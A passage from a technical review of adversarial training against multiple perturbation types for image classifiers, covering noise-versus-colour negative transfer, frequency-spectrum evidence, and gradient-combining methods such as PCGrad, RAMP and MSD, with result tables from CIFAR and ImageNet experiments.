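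The one-step joint model beat both specialists on their own attacks, but there are reasons to distrust this apparent positive transfer in both directions. The one-step noise specialist scored 90.5% under the fast gradient sign method, almost the same as its 91.1% without an attack. Another jointly trained variant scored 95.5% under that attack but only 91.8% without it. An attack that raises accuracy is failing, which suggests gradient masking. When Zhang and Wang increased the PGD test from 20 steps to 100, the joint model's noise accuracy fell from 64.0% to 52.7%. They report no 100-step score for the one-step noise specialist, so the joint model's advantage at 20 steps may not be real.

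Even more strangely, a joint model trained with a quarter of the noise budget and a third of the warp budget scored 67.5% against full-strength noise after 100 PGD steps, nearly 15 points more than the model trained at full strength. It is hard to see why weaker training would give so much more robustness. Attacks computed on a second jointly trained network and transferred to the full-strength joint model were less effective than direct attacks. This is the normal pattern when there is no severe masking, but it is a weaker check than AutoAttack.

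The warp scores have a separate weakness, because the attack relies on gradient steps, which Engstrom and colleagues found unreliable for rotations. Zhang and Wang report that gradient steps work fairly well for small free-form warps. But a warp that moves each of 1,024 pixels in two directions has 2,048 parameters, too many to check with a grid search.

How the attack combines the warp and the noise also matters. The two-stage algorithm gave 64.0% against noise and 68.0% against warps. Applying the warp and the noise as separate modules gave 48.7% and 49.4%, and updating both from a single gradient gave 32.6% and 44.9%. Masking may distort these figures, but they suggest that a badly built training attack can cause a poor joint score. Reversing the order of the warp and the noise changed each score by less than one point.

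Hsiung and colleagues trained on longer chains of changes, a method they call generalised adversarial training. They changed each training picture's hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, rotated it by up to 10 degrees and added l_infinity noise. Gradient steps set the strength of each change, and the order was either random or chosen to raise the loss. They started with networks that already resisted l_infinity noise because training from scratch was unstable. The table gives CIFAR-10 results under the strongest attack order found.

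| Accuracy, % | No attack | Five semantic changes | Five semantic changes and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2 | 44.2 | 0.0 |
| Noise only | 87.0 | 21.3 | 3.7 |
| Perceptual training | 82.4 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| Composite training, chosen order | 82.1 | 66.6 | 21.8 |

Composite training clearly beat the other methods on these chains, but Hsiung and colleagues did not compare it with a network trained only on the five semantic changes. Such a network might have scored more than 66.6%, so the experiment can't show how much training on the noise reduced semantic robustness.

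The paper gives more direct evidence that training on composite attacks can weaken robustness to attacks that include noise. On ImageNet, when the attacker changed the saturation and then added noise, the network trained only against noise classified about 30% of images correctly, compared with 24% for the composite-trained network. The noise-trained network did better in eight of ten pairings of noise with one semantic change, and the composite-trained network did better only when the change was to hue. Hsiung and colleagues note a trade-off between l_infinity and semantic robustness.

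The ordinary network resisted the semantic changes about twice as well as the noise-trained one. Laidlaw and Feizi, by contrast, found that noise training greatly improved resistance to their colour attack, but that attack could move each colour value by only 0.1. Hsiung and colleagues let the hue turn through the full colour circle and added rotation, and low sensitivity to small changes gives little protection against changes that large.

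Training against noise can still give a network a better starting point than ordinary training. In a simpler version of the method, Hsiung and colleagues applied random semantic changes to the training pictures, then used standard adversarial training against noise. Accuracy against the five semantic changes was 47.5% when the network started out resistant to noise and 28.5% when it started from ordinary training. The full method reached 67.8% on the same network design, so searching for harmful semantic changes also helped.

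### Seven attacks, five of them on colour

Xie and colleagues ran the main comparison of joint training on pixel noise and colour attacks. They trained on l_infinity noise, l_2 noise and five colour attacks: ACE, a lightness attack, a hue-and-saturation attack, Laidlaw and Feizi's recolouring attack and a photo-retouching attack. For each picture, they generated one altered copy per attack. They trained the same network design with different methods, including plain averaging; RAMP, which adjusts parameter gradients to balance several l_p norms; and MNG, which learns to generate extra training noise.

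The table gives results on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, for ResNet-34, a convolutional network.

| Accuracy, % | No attack | l_infinity | l_2 | ACE | Mean of five colour attacks | Mean of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 73.5 | 7.3 | 24.3 | 30.3 | 29.6 | 25.6 |
| MNG | 71.7 | 4.7 | 16.4 | 30.3 | 27.4 | 22.6 |
| RAMP | 51.3 | 25.5 | 36.7 | 2.9 | 6.2 | 13.3 |

The l_infinity specialist also scored 25.5%, so RAMP matched it against that noise, but RAMP had almost no resistance to ACE. Plain averaging and MNG resisted ACE much better but trailed the l_infinity specialist against noise by 18 and 21 points. Xie and colleagues take these results as support for their theory of incompatible input gradients.

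The noise losses are far larger than those in Tramèr and Boneh's or Rowe and colleagues' experiments with noise and rotations. Colour might conflict with noise more than rotation does, but the experiments also differ in the number of attacks, the network, the dataset and the training schedule, so the larger losses alone do not show that colour is the cause.

Because five of the seven attacks are colour attacks, plain averaging gives them five sevenths of the weight in the loss and gives l_infinity noise one seventh. A model that gives up some noise robustness to resist five related attacks may therefore be optimising its objective. Wang and colleagues warn that losses can also differ greatly in scale between attacks, so some attacks can dominate an average even when all have the same nominal weight.

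The averaged model classified 73.5% of unaltered pictures correctly, which also suggests that it had learned little noise robustness in the first place. Gaining noise robustness usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. In Zhang and Wang's CIFAR-100 experiment, a noise-trained network scored 59.9% on unaltered pictures and 22.6% under noise, and RAMP's 51.3% on unaltered pictures fits the same pattern. The averaged model and RAMP may therefore differ in how much accuracy they give up for noise robustness, as well as in how they handle the colour attacks.

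The uneven mix of two noise attacks and five colour attacks also affects the overall score. MNG beats RAMP by 9.3 points on the mean of all seven attacks, but if the two groups had equal weight, MNG would score 19.0% and RAMP 18.7%.

Xie and colleagues tested l_p noise with 100 attack steps but left the colour attacks at their training settings of ten steps. The colour scores are therefore looser upper bounds on robustness than the noise scores, though this matters less when comparing two models under the same attack. Xie and colleagues report the ACE specialist's score only as a line in a chart, so the colour loss cannot be read as exactly as the noise loss.

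### How the losses change with the data and the attacks

Xie and colleagues also trained each method on another set of five attacks: l_infinity noise, l_2 noise, ACE, a smooth warp and an on-manifold attack called GPGD. ACE, the colour attack, made up only a fifth of this set, as did l_infinity noise. The table gives ResNet-34's accuracy under l_infinity noise and then under ACE.

| l_infinity / ACE, % | CIFAR-10, seven attacks | CIFAR-10, five attacks | CIFAR-100, seven attacks | CIFAR-100, five attacks |
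|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 26.0 / 61.6 | 19.5 / 59.8 | 7.3 / 30.3 | 8.4 / 24.2 |
| MNG | 1.7 / 60.2 | 39.9 / 47.7 | 4.7 / 30.3 | 0.3 / 7.1 |
| RAMP | 3.3 / 38.4 | 19.6 / 42.8 | 25.5 / 2.9 | 24.0 / 1.3 |

RAMP kept its noise robustness and lost its colour robustness on CIFAR-100, but did the reverse on CIFAR-10 with the same seven attacks. A stable conflict between noise and colour robustness doesn't explain why RAMP lost a different one on each of two similar datasets of small photographs, though it might explain why a model has to lose one of them.

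MNG is even less consistent. On CIFAR-10, replacing four colour attacks with a warp and GPGD raised its noise accuracy from 1.7% to 39.9% but lowered its ACE accuracy by 12.5 points. On CIFAR-100, the same replacement lowered both scores, leaving the model with almost no noise robustness and little colour robustness. Xie and colleagues report each accuracy as a single figure, without a range over repeated runs, so unstable training or poorly suited settings could explain some of these changes.

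Under plain averaging, the steadiest of the three methods, noise robustness rose by only 1.1 points on CIFAR-100 and fell by 6.5 on CIFAR-10 when four of the five colour attacks were removed. If the number of colour attacks had caused the noise loss, noise robustness should have recovered. This is only a rough test, because the warp and GPGD received part of the weight previously given to colour and may also conflict with noise. A better experiment would train on one noise attack and one colour attack, vary their weights and compare each model with both specialists.

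How severely averaging and MNG lose robustness to noise also depends partly on the network. Xie and colleagues repeated the seven-attack experiment with MobileViT-XS, a small network that combines convolutions with a transformer. On CIFAR-100, plain averaging scored 17.8% against l_infinity noise and 13.0% against ACE, compared with 7.3% and 30.3% when used with ResNet-34. MNG scored almost the same as averaging on MobileViT-XS, at 19.1% and 13.9%. RAMP still did better against noise than against ACE, at 21.3% and 3.2%.

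These experiments give good evidence that joint training on many attacks can produce badly unbalanced models. They are weaker evidence for a specific conflict between l_p noise and colour, because the balance changes so much with the dataset, the network and the other attacks used in training.

### Attackers who combine changes

In Tramèr and Boneh's test of blended attacks, the attacker splits a fixed budget between two kinds of change. With an even split between rotation and noise, for example, the attacker can rotate a picture by up to 15 degrees, shift it by up to 1.5 pixels and add half the usual noise. The attacker tries random rotations and shifts, adds the most damaging noise it can find to each result and keeps the picture the model classifies worst.

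| Joint model's accuracy, % | Attacker picks one change | Attacker blends both |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, noise and rotation | 83.8 | 62.6 |
| CIFAR-10, noise and rotation | 65.7 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR-10, l_infinity and l_1 noise | 61.1 | 58.0 |

When the attacker combined rotation with noise, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 9.7 points, compared with 3.1 points when the attacker combined two kinds of noise. Models trained on either pair of attacks trailed models trained on a single attack by almost the same amount, so the gap between the pairs appears only when the attacker combines changes.

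Tramèr and Boneh showed that, against a linear classifier, a blend of two l_p attacks is no stronger than the better of the two alone, because its effect is a weighted average of their separate effects. Neural networks are often close to linear near a given image, so the same argument should roughly apply to them. It fails for rotations, because a rotation half as large can do more than half the damage, and the attacker can still add noise with half the noise budget.

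Rowe and colleagues argue that making the attacker divide the budget is unrealistic, because a rotated picture looks the same to people with or without full-strength noise. When they allowed both changes at full strength, the union accuracy of the model trained on the worse of the two attacks fell from 49.9% to 14.3%.

Training only on the combined attack raised accuracy under that attack to just 19.4% and substantially reduced accuracy against each attack alone. The combined pictures may have been too difficult to learn from without easier ones, much as Kamath and colleagues' networks did worse when trained on full-strength noise and rotations from the start. Choosing at random between noise, rotation and their combination worked much better, raising accuracy under the combined attack to 35.3%. Accuracy was 1.2 points lower against noise and 1.4 points lower against rotations than for the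 model trained on the worse of the two. Training also took about 30 hours instead of 50.

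## Measurements of the attacks in the frequency spectrum

Pixel noise mostly alters fine detail, while a colour shift alters broad areas. According to the spectral explanation of negative transfer, a network has to rely on different features to resist each attack, so the two training objectives conflict. Researchers have tested parts of this explanation by measuring which spatial frequencies the attacks change and which ones networks use.

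### Spatial frequencies

A spatial frequency is the number of times a pattern of light and dark repeats across a picture. A clear sky consists almost entirely of low frequencies, while fur and grass also contain high ones. The Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of striped waves, each with its own frequency and direction. For one colour channel of N × N values x(m, n), the wave with u cycles down the picture and v cycles across it has the coefficient

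F(u, v) = sum over m and n of x(m, n) e^(−2πi(um + vn)/N)

Each coefficient is a complex number. Its size gives the strength of a wave, and its angle, called the phase, gives the position of the wave's stripes. A 32 × 32 channel has 1,024 coefficients. The transform is reversible, so a filter can set some coefficients to zero and turn the rest back into a picture. A low-pass filter keeps the low frequencies, which blurs the picture, and a high-pass filter keeps the high ones.

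Adding the same amount to every value changes only F(0, 0), the lowest frequency, and adding a fine checkerboard changes only the highest frequency. Energy is the sum of the squared strengths. Independent random noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies on average, so the nine lowest contain 0.9% of it. Researchers still call such noise high-frequency because photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies.

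### Spectra and clusters

Xie and colleagues compared the spectra of l_infinity noise and the colour attack ACE on CIFAR-100. The noise had its energy at higher frequencies, while ACE produced low-frequency colour shifts across the whole picture. They present these spectra as images and do not give the percentage of energy in each band.

Each spectrum is first converted from red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels. The measurements used to tell attacks apart automatically are the share of energy in the low, middle and high bands of each channel, the hue in each band, and the balance between the two colour channels.

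They also plotted l_infinity noise, l_2 noise, ACE, a smooth warp and GPGD with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together on a flat map. The five attacks overlapped heavily in pixel space, but each formed its own cluster in frequency space.

This separation must come from how the features summarise the spectrum, for example by discarding phase, and not from the Fourier transform alone. With suitable scaling, the transform preserves the Euclidean distance between any two images, and t-SNE normally works from such distances. Hue features could also identify a colour attack whatever its frequency.

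Attacks can form separate clusters without their defences conflicting. The two kinds of pixel noise, l_2 and l_infinity, form separate clusters, but Kang and colleagues found that training on l_2 noise gave nearly as much l_infinity robustness as training on l_infinity noise.

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the spectra of different attacks often overlap substantially, which is one reason their method groups attacks instead of treating each separately. An attack's spectrum can also change with its goal. When they designed the attacks to fool the classifier that identifies attack types, its accuracy on l_infinity noise fell almost to zero, which they attribute to a large change in the noise's spectrum. The classifier still recognised a lightness attack, whose changes are confined to low frequencies.

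### Which corruptions adversarial training helps and harms

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, provide the main evidence that noise training changes which frequencies a network uses. They tested six CIFAR-10 networks on 15 kinds of common image corruption, each at five severities: one trained normally, one trained adversarially, one trained with random noise, two that filter every image before classifying it, and one trained with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations. They removed brightness and contrast changes from AutoAugment because the 15 corruptions include them. The table gives each network's accuracy averaged over the five severities.

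| Accuracy, % | Ordinary | Adversarial | Random noise | Low-pass | High-pass | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No damage | 96.3 | 87.3 | 93.7 | 92.4 | 93.8 | 96.9 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 87.1 | 92.4 | 90.0 | 92.8 | 96.4 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 | 57.0 | 69.2 | 78.1 | 95.3 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 81.9 | 88.1 | 94.6 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 82.1 | 79.1 | 89.3 | 64.5 | 88.4 |
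| Shot noise | 67.7 | 82.8 | 92.3 | 74.5 | 53.7 | 78.3 |

Fog and contrast changes are concentrated at low frequencies, while blur and noise affect high frequencies more. Adversarial training raised accuracy under blur and noise and lowered it under fog, contrast and brightness changes. Yin and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes a network rely less on high frequencies and more on low ones, so the network becomes more vulnerable to changes in the low ones. The low-pass filter also forces a network to rely on low frequencies and produces a similar pattern of gains and losses, which is better evidence for this mechanism than a correlation would be.

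The results are less clear for simple colour changes. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 9.0 points on undamaged pictures, 7.9 under brightness changes and 5.3 under contrast changes. Under brightness changes, the adversarially trained network kept 99.8% of its accuracy on undamaged pictures, and the ordinary network kept 98.6%. Only under fog was there a clear extra loss, with the adversarially trained network keeping 83% and the ordinary network 93%. These averages may hide harm under severe changes. Yin and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial training cut accuracy under the most severe contrast change from 85.7% to 55.3%.

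AutoAugment improved accuracy under all but one of the 15 types of image corruption, so a network can become more resistant to low-frequency and high-frequency corruption at the same time. This result may not extend to worst-case attacks, which are much harder to resist.

Later studies also find that networks are vulnerable to damage in the frequencies they rely on. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that fog cut accuracy by up to 70% on tasks that depend on texture, because the networks had learned low-frequency shortcuts. Removing those frequencies restored up to 40%. The training schedule in *FastDINOv2* (2025) made a network more robust to low-frequency damage and more sensitive to high-frequency damage, the opposite of the effect of noise training.

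### Pixel noise is not always high-frequency

An l_2 budget limits all frequencies equally, because the Fourier transform preserves the l_2 norm. To first order, the most damaging l_2 noise is a multiple of the input gradient, so its spectrum shows which frequencies the network is sensitive to. An l_infinity attack instead follows the sign of each entry in the gradient, which adds some high frequencies. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) measured the spectrum of the input gradient and found that it depends on the dataset, the training method and the architecture.

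The frequencies at which attacks act depend heavily on the dataset. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) found that attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks acted mostly at high frequencies, but attacks on ordinary Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet networks already acted at low and middle ones. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), an ordinary ImageNet network likewise depended less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart.

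Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, filtered the noise before adding it to the picture. The high-frequency part did more damage on CIFAR-10, but the low-frequency part did more on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Xie and colleagues show that l_p noise on CIFAR-100 is concentrated at higher frequencies. Both findings can be true, since the band that holds most of the noise's energy need not do most of the damage.

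The effect of each frequency band also depends on the model's architecture. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked images and then progressively restored their frequencies from low to high. The accuracy of convolutional networks rose to about 40%, then fell to zero as the middle and high frequencies returned. Transformers were already losing accuracy at low and middle frequencies. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) found that PGD confined to low frequencies worked about as well against vision-language models as PGD confined to high ones.

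The noise also depends on how robust the network is. On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues found that PGD spread its changes fairly evenly over all frequencies when it attacked an ordinary network, but concentrated them at low frequencies, where natural pictures also have most of their content, when it attacked an adversarially trained one. Chen and colleagues also found that low and middle frequencies cause most of the damage to adversarially trained networks. Joint training runs its attacks against the current network, so as the network becomes more robust, the noise should shift towards the frequencies that colour attacks change. A difference in frequency between the two attacks that was measured on an ordinary network may therefore largely disappear during training.

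Adversarial noise may be hard to separate from image content even where the two differ. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) used wavelets, which record position as well as frequency, and found most of the noise in the higher part of the low-frequency band. It could not completely separate this noise from the image.

### Relying on low frequencies is not the same as robustness

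If noise training worked mainly by making a network rely on low frequencies, training on blurred pictures should work too. Huang and colleagues tested this by training a CIFAR-10 network only on the lowest 16 × 16 frequencies of each picture.

| Accuracy, % | Lowest 8 × 8 frequencies | Lowest 16 × 16 | Whole picture | l_infinity noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.9 | 46.7 | 94.4 | 0.0 |
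| Trained on low frequencies only | 45.3 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 0.05 |
| Noise-trained | 57.8 | 78.6 | 82.0 | 51.7 |

The lower two networks both rely mainly on low frequencies, but only the noise-trained one resists noise. A shift towards low frequencies therefore accompanies robustness but is not enough to produce it. The effect of frequency constraints also depends on the dataset. In *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021) report that the same constraint led to robust accuracies up to 41 points apart.

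Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, give an even clearer example of a correlation that is not causal. They studied networks trained to make their internal responses resemble activity in the human visual cortex. This training also makes the networks more robust to noise. Across these networks and their controls, robustness had a rank correlation of 0.98 with reliance on a middle band of frequencies that people use to recognise objects, and 0.87 with reliance on very low frequencies.

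Shao and colleagues then trained networks to prefer each band directly, by scrambling the other frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training images. Favouring the middle band reduced robustness, and favouring it more strongly reduced it further. Favouring low frequencies helped slightly at best, even though it changed which frequencies the networks relied on far more than the brain-based training had. The brain-based networks probably learned features that happen to lie in those bands.

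### What would show that frequency causes the loss

Yin and colleagues found evidence directly against a purely spectral explanation. They trained a network on random "fog noise" with the same average strength as real fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency changes in general, but its accuracy on foggy pictures fell from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the heaviest. Training on one kind of change can therefore reduce robustness to another with the same average spectrum. Real fog has a structure that random noise lacks and that the average spectrum does not capture.

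l_infinity and l_2 noise are compatible even though their spectra cluster separately. Together with the previous result, this means that different spectra are neither necessary nor sufficient for negative transfer. They could still contribute to negative transfer between pixel noise and colour attacks, but colour attacks also make larger changes, apply the same function to every pixel and may alter hue without altering brightness. In Xie and colleagues' ablation, removing the frequency processing lowers average accuracy by 2.5 points, which shows that the processing helps their defence but not why negative transfer occurs.

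A decisive experiment would vary only the frequency of the attacks. Researchers could train one network on two l_2 attacks with equal budgets, each confined to its own frequency band, and compare it with specialist networks trained on each band alone. If frequency causes the negative transfer, the joint network's loss of accuracy relative to the specialists should grow as the bands move apart and disappear when they coincide. For colour attacks, researchers could reverse the direction of the colour shift in alternate stripes of the image. Narrowing the stripes would raise the frequency without changing the size of the shift at each pixel. Attacks of equal size may still differ in difficulty, so researchers should also match the specialists' accuracies as closely as possible.

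Several existing experiments cover part of this design. Yin and colleagues varied only the frequency of random noise, keeping its l_2 norm at 8 per colour channel, a typical change of 0.25 per pixel value. With noise at only the nine lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. With high-frequency noise, the adversarially trained network did far better. Frequency therefore affects which network does better even when the size of the noise is fixed, at least for large random changes.

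Whether adversarially trained networks are vulnerable to small, worst-case low-frequency changes depends on the dataset. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) confined l_infinity attacks to different frequency bands without changing the budget. On ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255, low-frequency attacks fooled adversarially trained networks about as easily as undefended ones. On CIFAR-10, with the usual budget of 8/255, confining the attack to the lowest 4 × 4 frequencies reduced its success rate against Mądry and colleagues' network from 54.6% to 26.5%. This network was therefore not especially weak to small low-frequency changes, and its weakness to colour attacks may have more to do with the size of the changes they make.

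Sharma and colleagues leave open whether the ImageNet networks were weak because low-frequency robustness is inherently difficult or because their training rarely included low-frequency noise. If the training was the cause, joint training could fix the weakness without any conflict.

Maiya and colleagues came closest to the decisive experiment. They trained networks against attacks confined to one of four frequency bands or to one of 64 single frequencies. Each network resisted attacks at the frequencies it had trained on. Networks trained on middle or high frequencies also resisted attacks at a fairly wide range of other frequencies, while those trained on low frequencies resisted a narrower range. This resembles the asymmetry between noise and colour training, but it occurs without any colour attack.

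Maiya and colleagues also trained networks on mixtures of low- and high-frequency noise. On Tiny ImageNet, giving more weight to low frequencies raised robustness and lowered ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose and then fell steeply, so a mixture did better than either extreme. This is some evidence against a strong conflict between the bands on CIFAR-10, but they combined both bands in a single perturbation and did not compare the mixed networks with networks specialized for each band.

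## Experiments that change how one network combines its gradients

If conflicting parameter gradients cause negative transfer, a training rule that reconciles them should bring a joint network closer to the specialists. In a comparison over 21 attacks, most of them semantic, the best-known rule of this kind scored only about one point higher than plain averaging, a smaller difference than changing the attacks' weights made.

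No rule for combining gradients can remove a true trade-off between attacks. With two attacks, training on the average of the two losses settles where the mean of their parameter gradients is zero, so the gradients are either both zero or equal and opposite. If they are opposite, any small step that lowers one loss raises the other. A negative cosine late in training is therefore normal for a joint network that still makes errors under both attacks. A better rule could still lead the weights to a different stopping point where the network resists both attacks better, but higher accuracy against one attack and lower accuracy against the other would only be a different compromise.

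### Projecting one gradient off another

Yu and colleagues proposed PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". When the inner product of two parameter gradients is negative, PCGrad removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

g_A becomes g_A − (⟨g_A, g_B⟩ / ‖g_B‖²) g_B, and likewise for g_B

In the earlier example, the gradients are (4, 1) for attack A and (−1, 1) for attack B. Their inner product is −3 and the squared length of B's gradient is 2, so A's gradient becomes (4, 1) + 1.5 × (−1, 1) = (2.5, 2.5), which is perpendicular to B's. In the same way, B's gradient becomes (−0.29, 1.18). The table compares a step along the mean of the original gradients with a step along the mean of the projected ones, at a learning rate of 0.1.

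| | Mean gradient | Change in A's loss | Change in B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | (1.5, 1) | −0.70 | +0.05 |
| PCGrad | (1.10, 1.84) | −0.63 | −0.07 |

PCGrad turns a small loss for B into a small gain, while hurting A only slightly. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, prove that PCGrad is equivalent to reweighting the losses at every step, so the same step can be taken without any projection. In the example, the sum of the projected gradients equals 1.18 times A's original gradient plus 2.5 times B's, so PCGrad gives B about twice A's weight.

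The projection removes the conflict but leaves much of the imbalance. A's loss still falls 8.5 times as fast as B's, which is the square of the ratio of the original gradients' lengths. *Tackling Failure Modes of PINNs and PIKANs Using Conflict-Free Gradients* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, proves that PCGrad with two losses depends on the square of the gradients' relative lengths. Rescaling the projected gradients to equal length makes the dependence linear, which would reduce the 8.5 in this example to 2.9.

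Yu and colleagues prove that, with two tasks, one PCGrad step can lower the combined loss more than an ordinary gradient step when the gradients conflict strongly, their lengths differ enough, the curvature is high and the step is long. With three or more tasks, PCGrad projects each gradient off the others one after another, and a later projection can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) gives an example in which the final step still raises one of the losses.

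### Methods built for several kinds of pixel noise

Most methods designed for joint adversarial training change something other than how gradients combine. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) changes the attack. The worst-case recipe runs each attack to the end and keeps the most harmful result. The paper's method, multi steepest descent (MSD), makes this choice at every step of a single attack. From the current noise, it tries one step in each norm, brings each result back within that norm's budget and continues from the one with the highest loss.

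The steps distribute their changes across pixels differently. If the input gradient for three pixel values is (3, −1, 0.5), the l_infinity step changes all three by the same amount, the l_2 step changes them in proportion to the gradient, and the l_1 step changes only the first. By switching between these steps, MSD can find noise that no separate attack would reach. Maini and colleagues report a union accuracy of 47.0% on CIFAR-10 and 58.4% on MNIST, compared with 40.6% and 42.1% for simpler combinations. As they describe it, MSD requires every attack to have an l_p budget, so it does not directly cover rotations or colour changes.

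E-AT, from Croce and Hein's paper on quick fine-tuning, saves computation by training on one attack per batch and leaving out l_2 noise. At the usual budgets, a network that resists both l_infinity and l_1 noise also resists most l_2 noise. E-AT picks each attack with a probability proportional to the network's recent error under it. If the error is 60% under l_infinity noise and 40% under l_1 noise, it picks l_infinity noise 60% of the time.

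MNG, by Madaan, Shin and Hwang, also trains on one randomly chosen attack at a time, alongside the noise it generates.

*RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) combines two ideas, one of which, logit pairing, addresses the conflict between attacks. Logits are the class scores that a network converts into probabilities. For each picture, RAMP generates an l_infinity version and an l_1 version. If the network classifies the l_infinity version correctly, RAMP penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predictions for the two versions. In a two-class task, if the network gives the correct label a probability of 80% on the l_infinity version and 50% on the l_1 version, the penalty is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19. The penalty is zero when the predictions match. RAMP adds it to the loss from the worst-case recipe.

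RAMP's other idea, gradient projection, reconciles adversarial training with training on unaltered pictures, rather than one attack with another. In each epoch, RAMP trains one copy of the network on unaltered pictures and another on attacked ones, then calculates the cosine between their weight changes in each layer. If the cosine is positive, RAMP multiplies the change from unaltered pictures by it and averages the result with the adversarial change. Otherwise, it discards the change from unaltered pictures. With l_infinity noise alone, this raised robust accuracy from 47.4% to 48.3%. Neither of RAMP's ideas targets colour attacks, which may be one reason for its uneven results in Xie and colleagues' experiments.

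Jiang and Singh compared these methods on CIFAR-10, using networks trained from scratch and tested with AutoAttack. They took the scores for the other methods from Croce and Hein.

| Accuracy, % | No attack | l_infinity | l_2 | l_1 | Average of three | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling recipe | 83.9 | 40.7 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 54.2 | 40.4 |
| Average recipe | 84.6 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 53.8 | 40.1 |
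| Worst-case recipe | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 53.4 | 44.0 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 53.4 | 43.9 |
| E-AT | 82.2 | 42.7 | 67.5 | 53.6 | 54.6 | 42.4 |
| RAMP, strong pairing | 81.2 | 46.0 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 53.4 | 44.6 |

The l_infinity and l_1 scores each vary by more than five points between methods, but the averages vary by only 1.2. Methods that do better against l_infinity noise do worse against l_1 noise. RAMP has the best union score because it does best against l_infinity noise, which is the hardest attack for every method here. MSD also no longer has the large advantage over the worst-case recipe that it had in Maini and colleagues' experiments.

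A better method can improve robustness to several attacks at once. When Jiang and Singh fine-tuned a larger network that had trained on extra data, RAMP scored 55.9% against l_infinity noise and 55.7% against l_1 noise, compared with 51.8% and 53.3% for E-AT, with no loss against l_2 noise and almost none on unaltered pictures. On ImageNet, though, RAMP raised a transformer's l_1 accuracy from 23.8% to 30.0% and lowered its l_infinity accuracy from 38.1% to 35.7%.

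The right pair of attacks to train on also depends on the budgets. When Jiang and Singh tripled the l_2 budget to 1.5, E-AT's union accuracy fell to 25.5%, because E-AT never trains on l_2 perturbations. The worst-case recipe scored 35.6% and RAMP 37.1%.

### When one attack controls every update

The worst-case recipe and MSD train the network on whichever change to each picture does the most harm. *Cooperation or Competition* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues) studies what happens when the most harmful change always comes from the same kind of attack. It treats joint training as a bargaining game in which each attack is a player and the players must agree on a direction for updating the network's weights. Each update uses a weighted sum of the players' gradients, with coefficients that add up to 1. If one player's coefficient is 1 at every step, that player dominates the game, and the other attacks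 have no influence on training.

Their example is a linear classifier on a task like Tramèr and Boneh's, with one strong feature and d weak ones. For a linear classifier with weights w, the damage from noise is exactly the l_infinity budget times the sum of the absolute weights, the l_2 budget times the length of w, or the l_1 budget times the largest absolute weight. If a classifier of length 1 spreads its weight evenly over 3,072 features, the usual CIFAR-10 budgets give damages of 1.74, 0.5 and 0.22, respectively. The l_infinity attack does the most damage, even though an l_1 attacker can change a single feature much more.

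Domination can prevent training from converging. Suppose each weak feature has a mean of 0.1 in the direction of the correct label and the l_infinity budget is 0.2. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attack shifts the mean to −0.1. Training on the attacked data then makes the weight negative, so the next attack shifts the feature the other way and training makes the weight positive again. *Cooperation or Competition* proves that the signs of these weights flip at every step under both the worst-case recipe and MSD. For a more general model with convex losses, it proves that the average recipe lowers the overall loss, whereas a dominated game raises it.

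On deep networks, however, the same paper reports that the worst-case recipe and MSD outperform averaging, as they do by union accuracy in the table above. It attributes this to the different dynamics of non-convex training. The proofs therefore identify a possible failure but do not explain the losses in practice.

The proposed remedy, AdaptiveBudget, adjusts the attack budgets for each batch. It compares the lengths of the three attacks' gradients, then enlarges the budget of the attack with the longest gradient and shrinks the budget of the one with the shortest. If the lengths are 4, 2 and 1, the first budget doubles and the last halves. This makes the dominant attack even stronger at first, but the network is expected to learn to resist it, which would shorten its gradient and let the other attacks dominate. AdaptiveBudget improved the overall robust accuracy of the average recipe, the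 worst-case recipe and MSD on three datasets, but the experiments used only pixel noise.

### How far one attack can safely move the weights

Training on one attack at a time lets the weights drift towards the most recent attack. Wang and colleagues, who produced the fine-tuning matrix, derived their limit on this drift for two attacks.

Let R be the average of the two robust losses, and suppose that training on one attack moves the weights by Δ. A Taylor expansion gives

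R(θ + Δ) − R(θ) ≈ ⟨∇R, Δ⟩ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ
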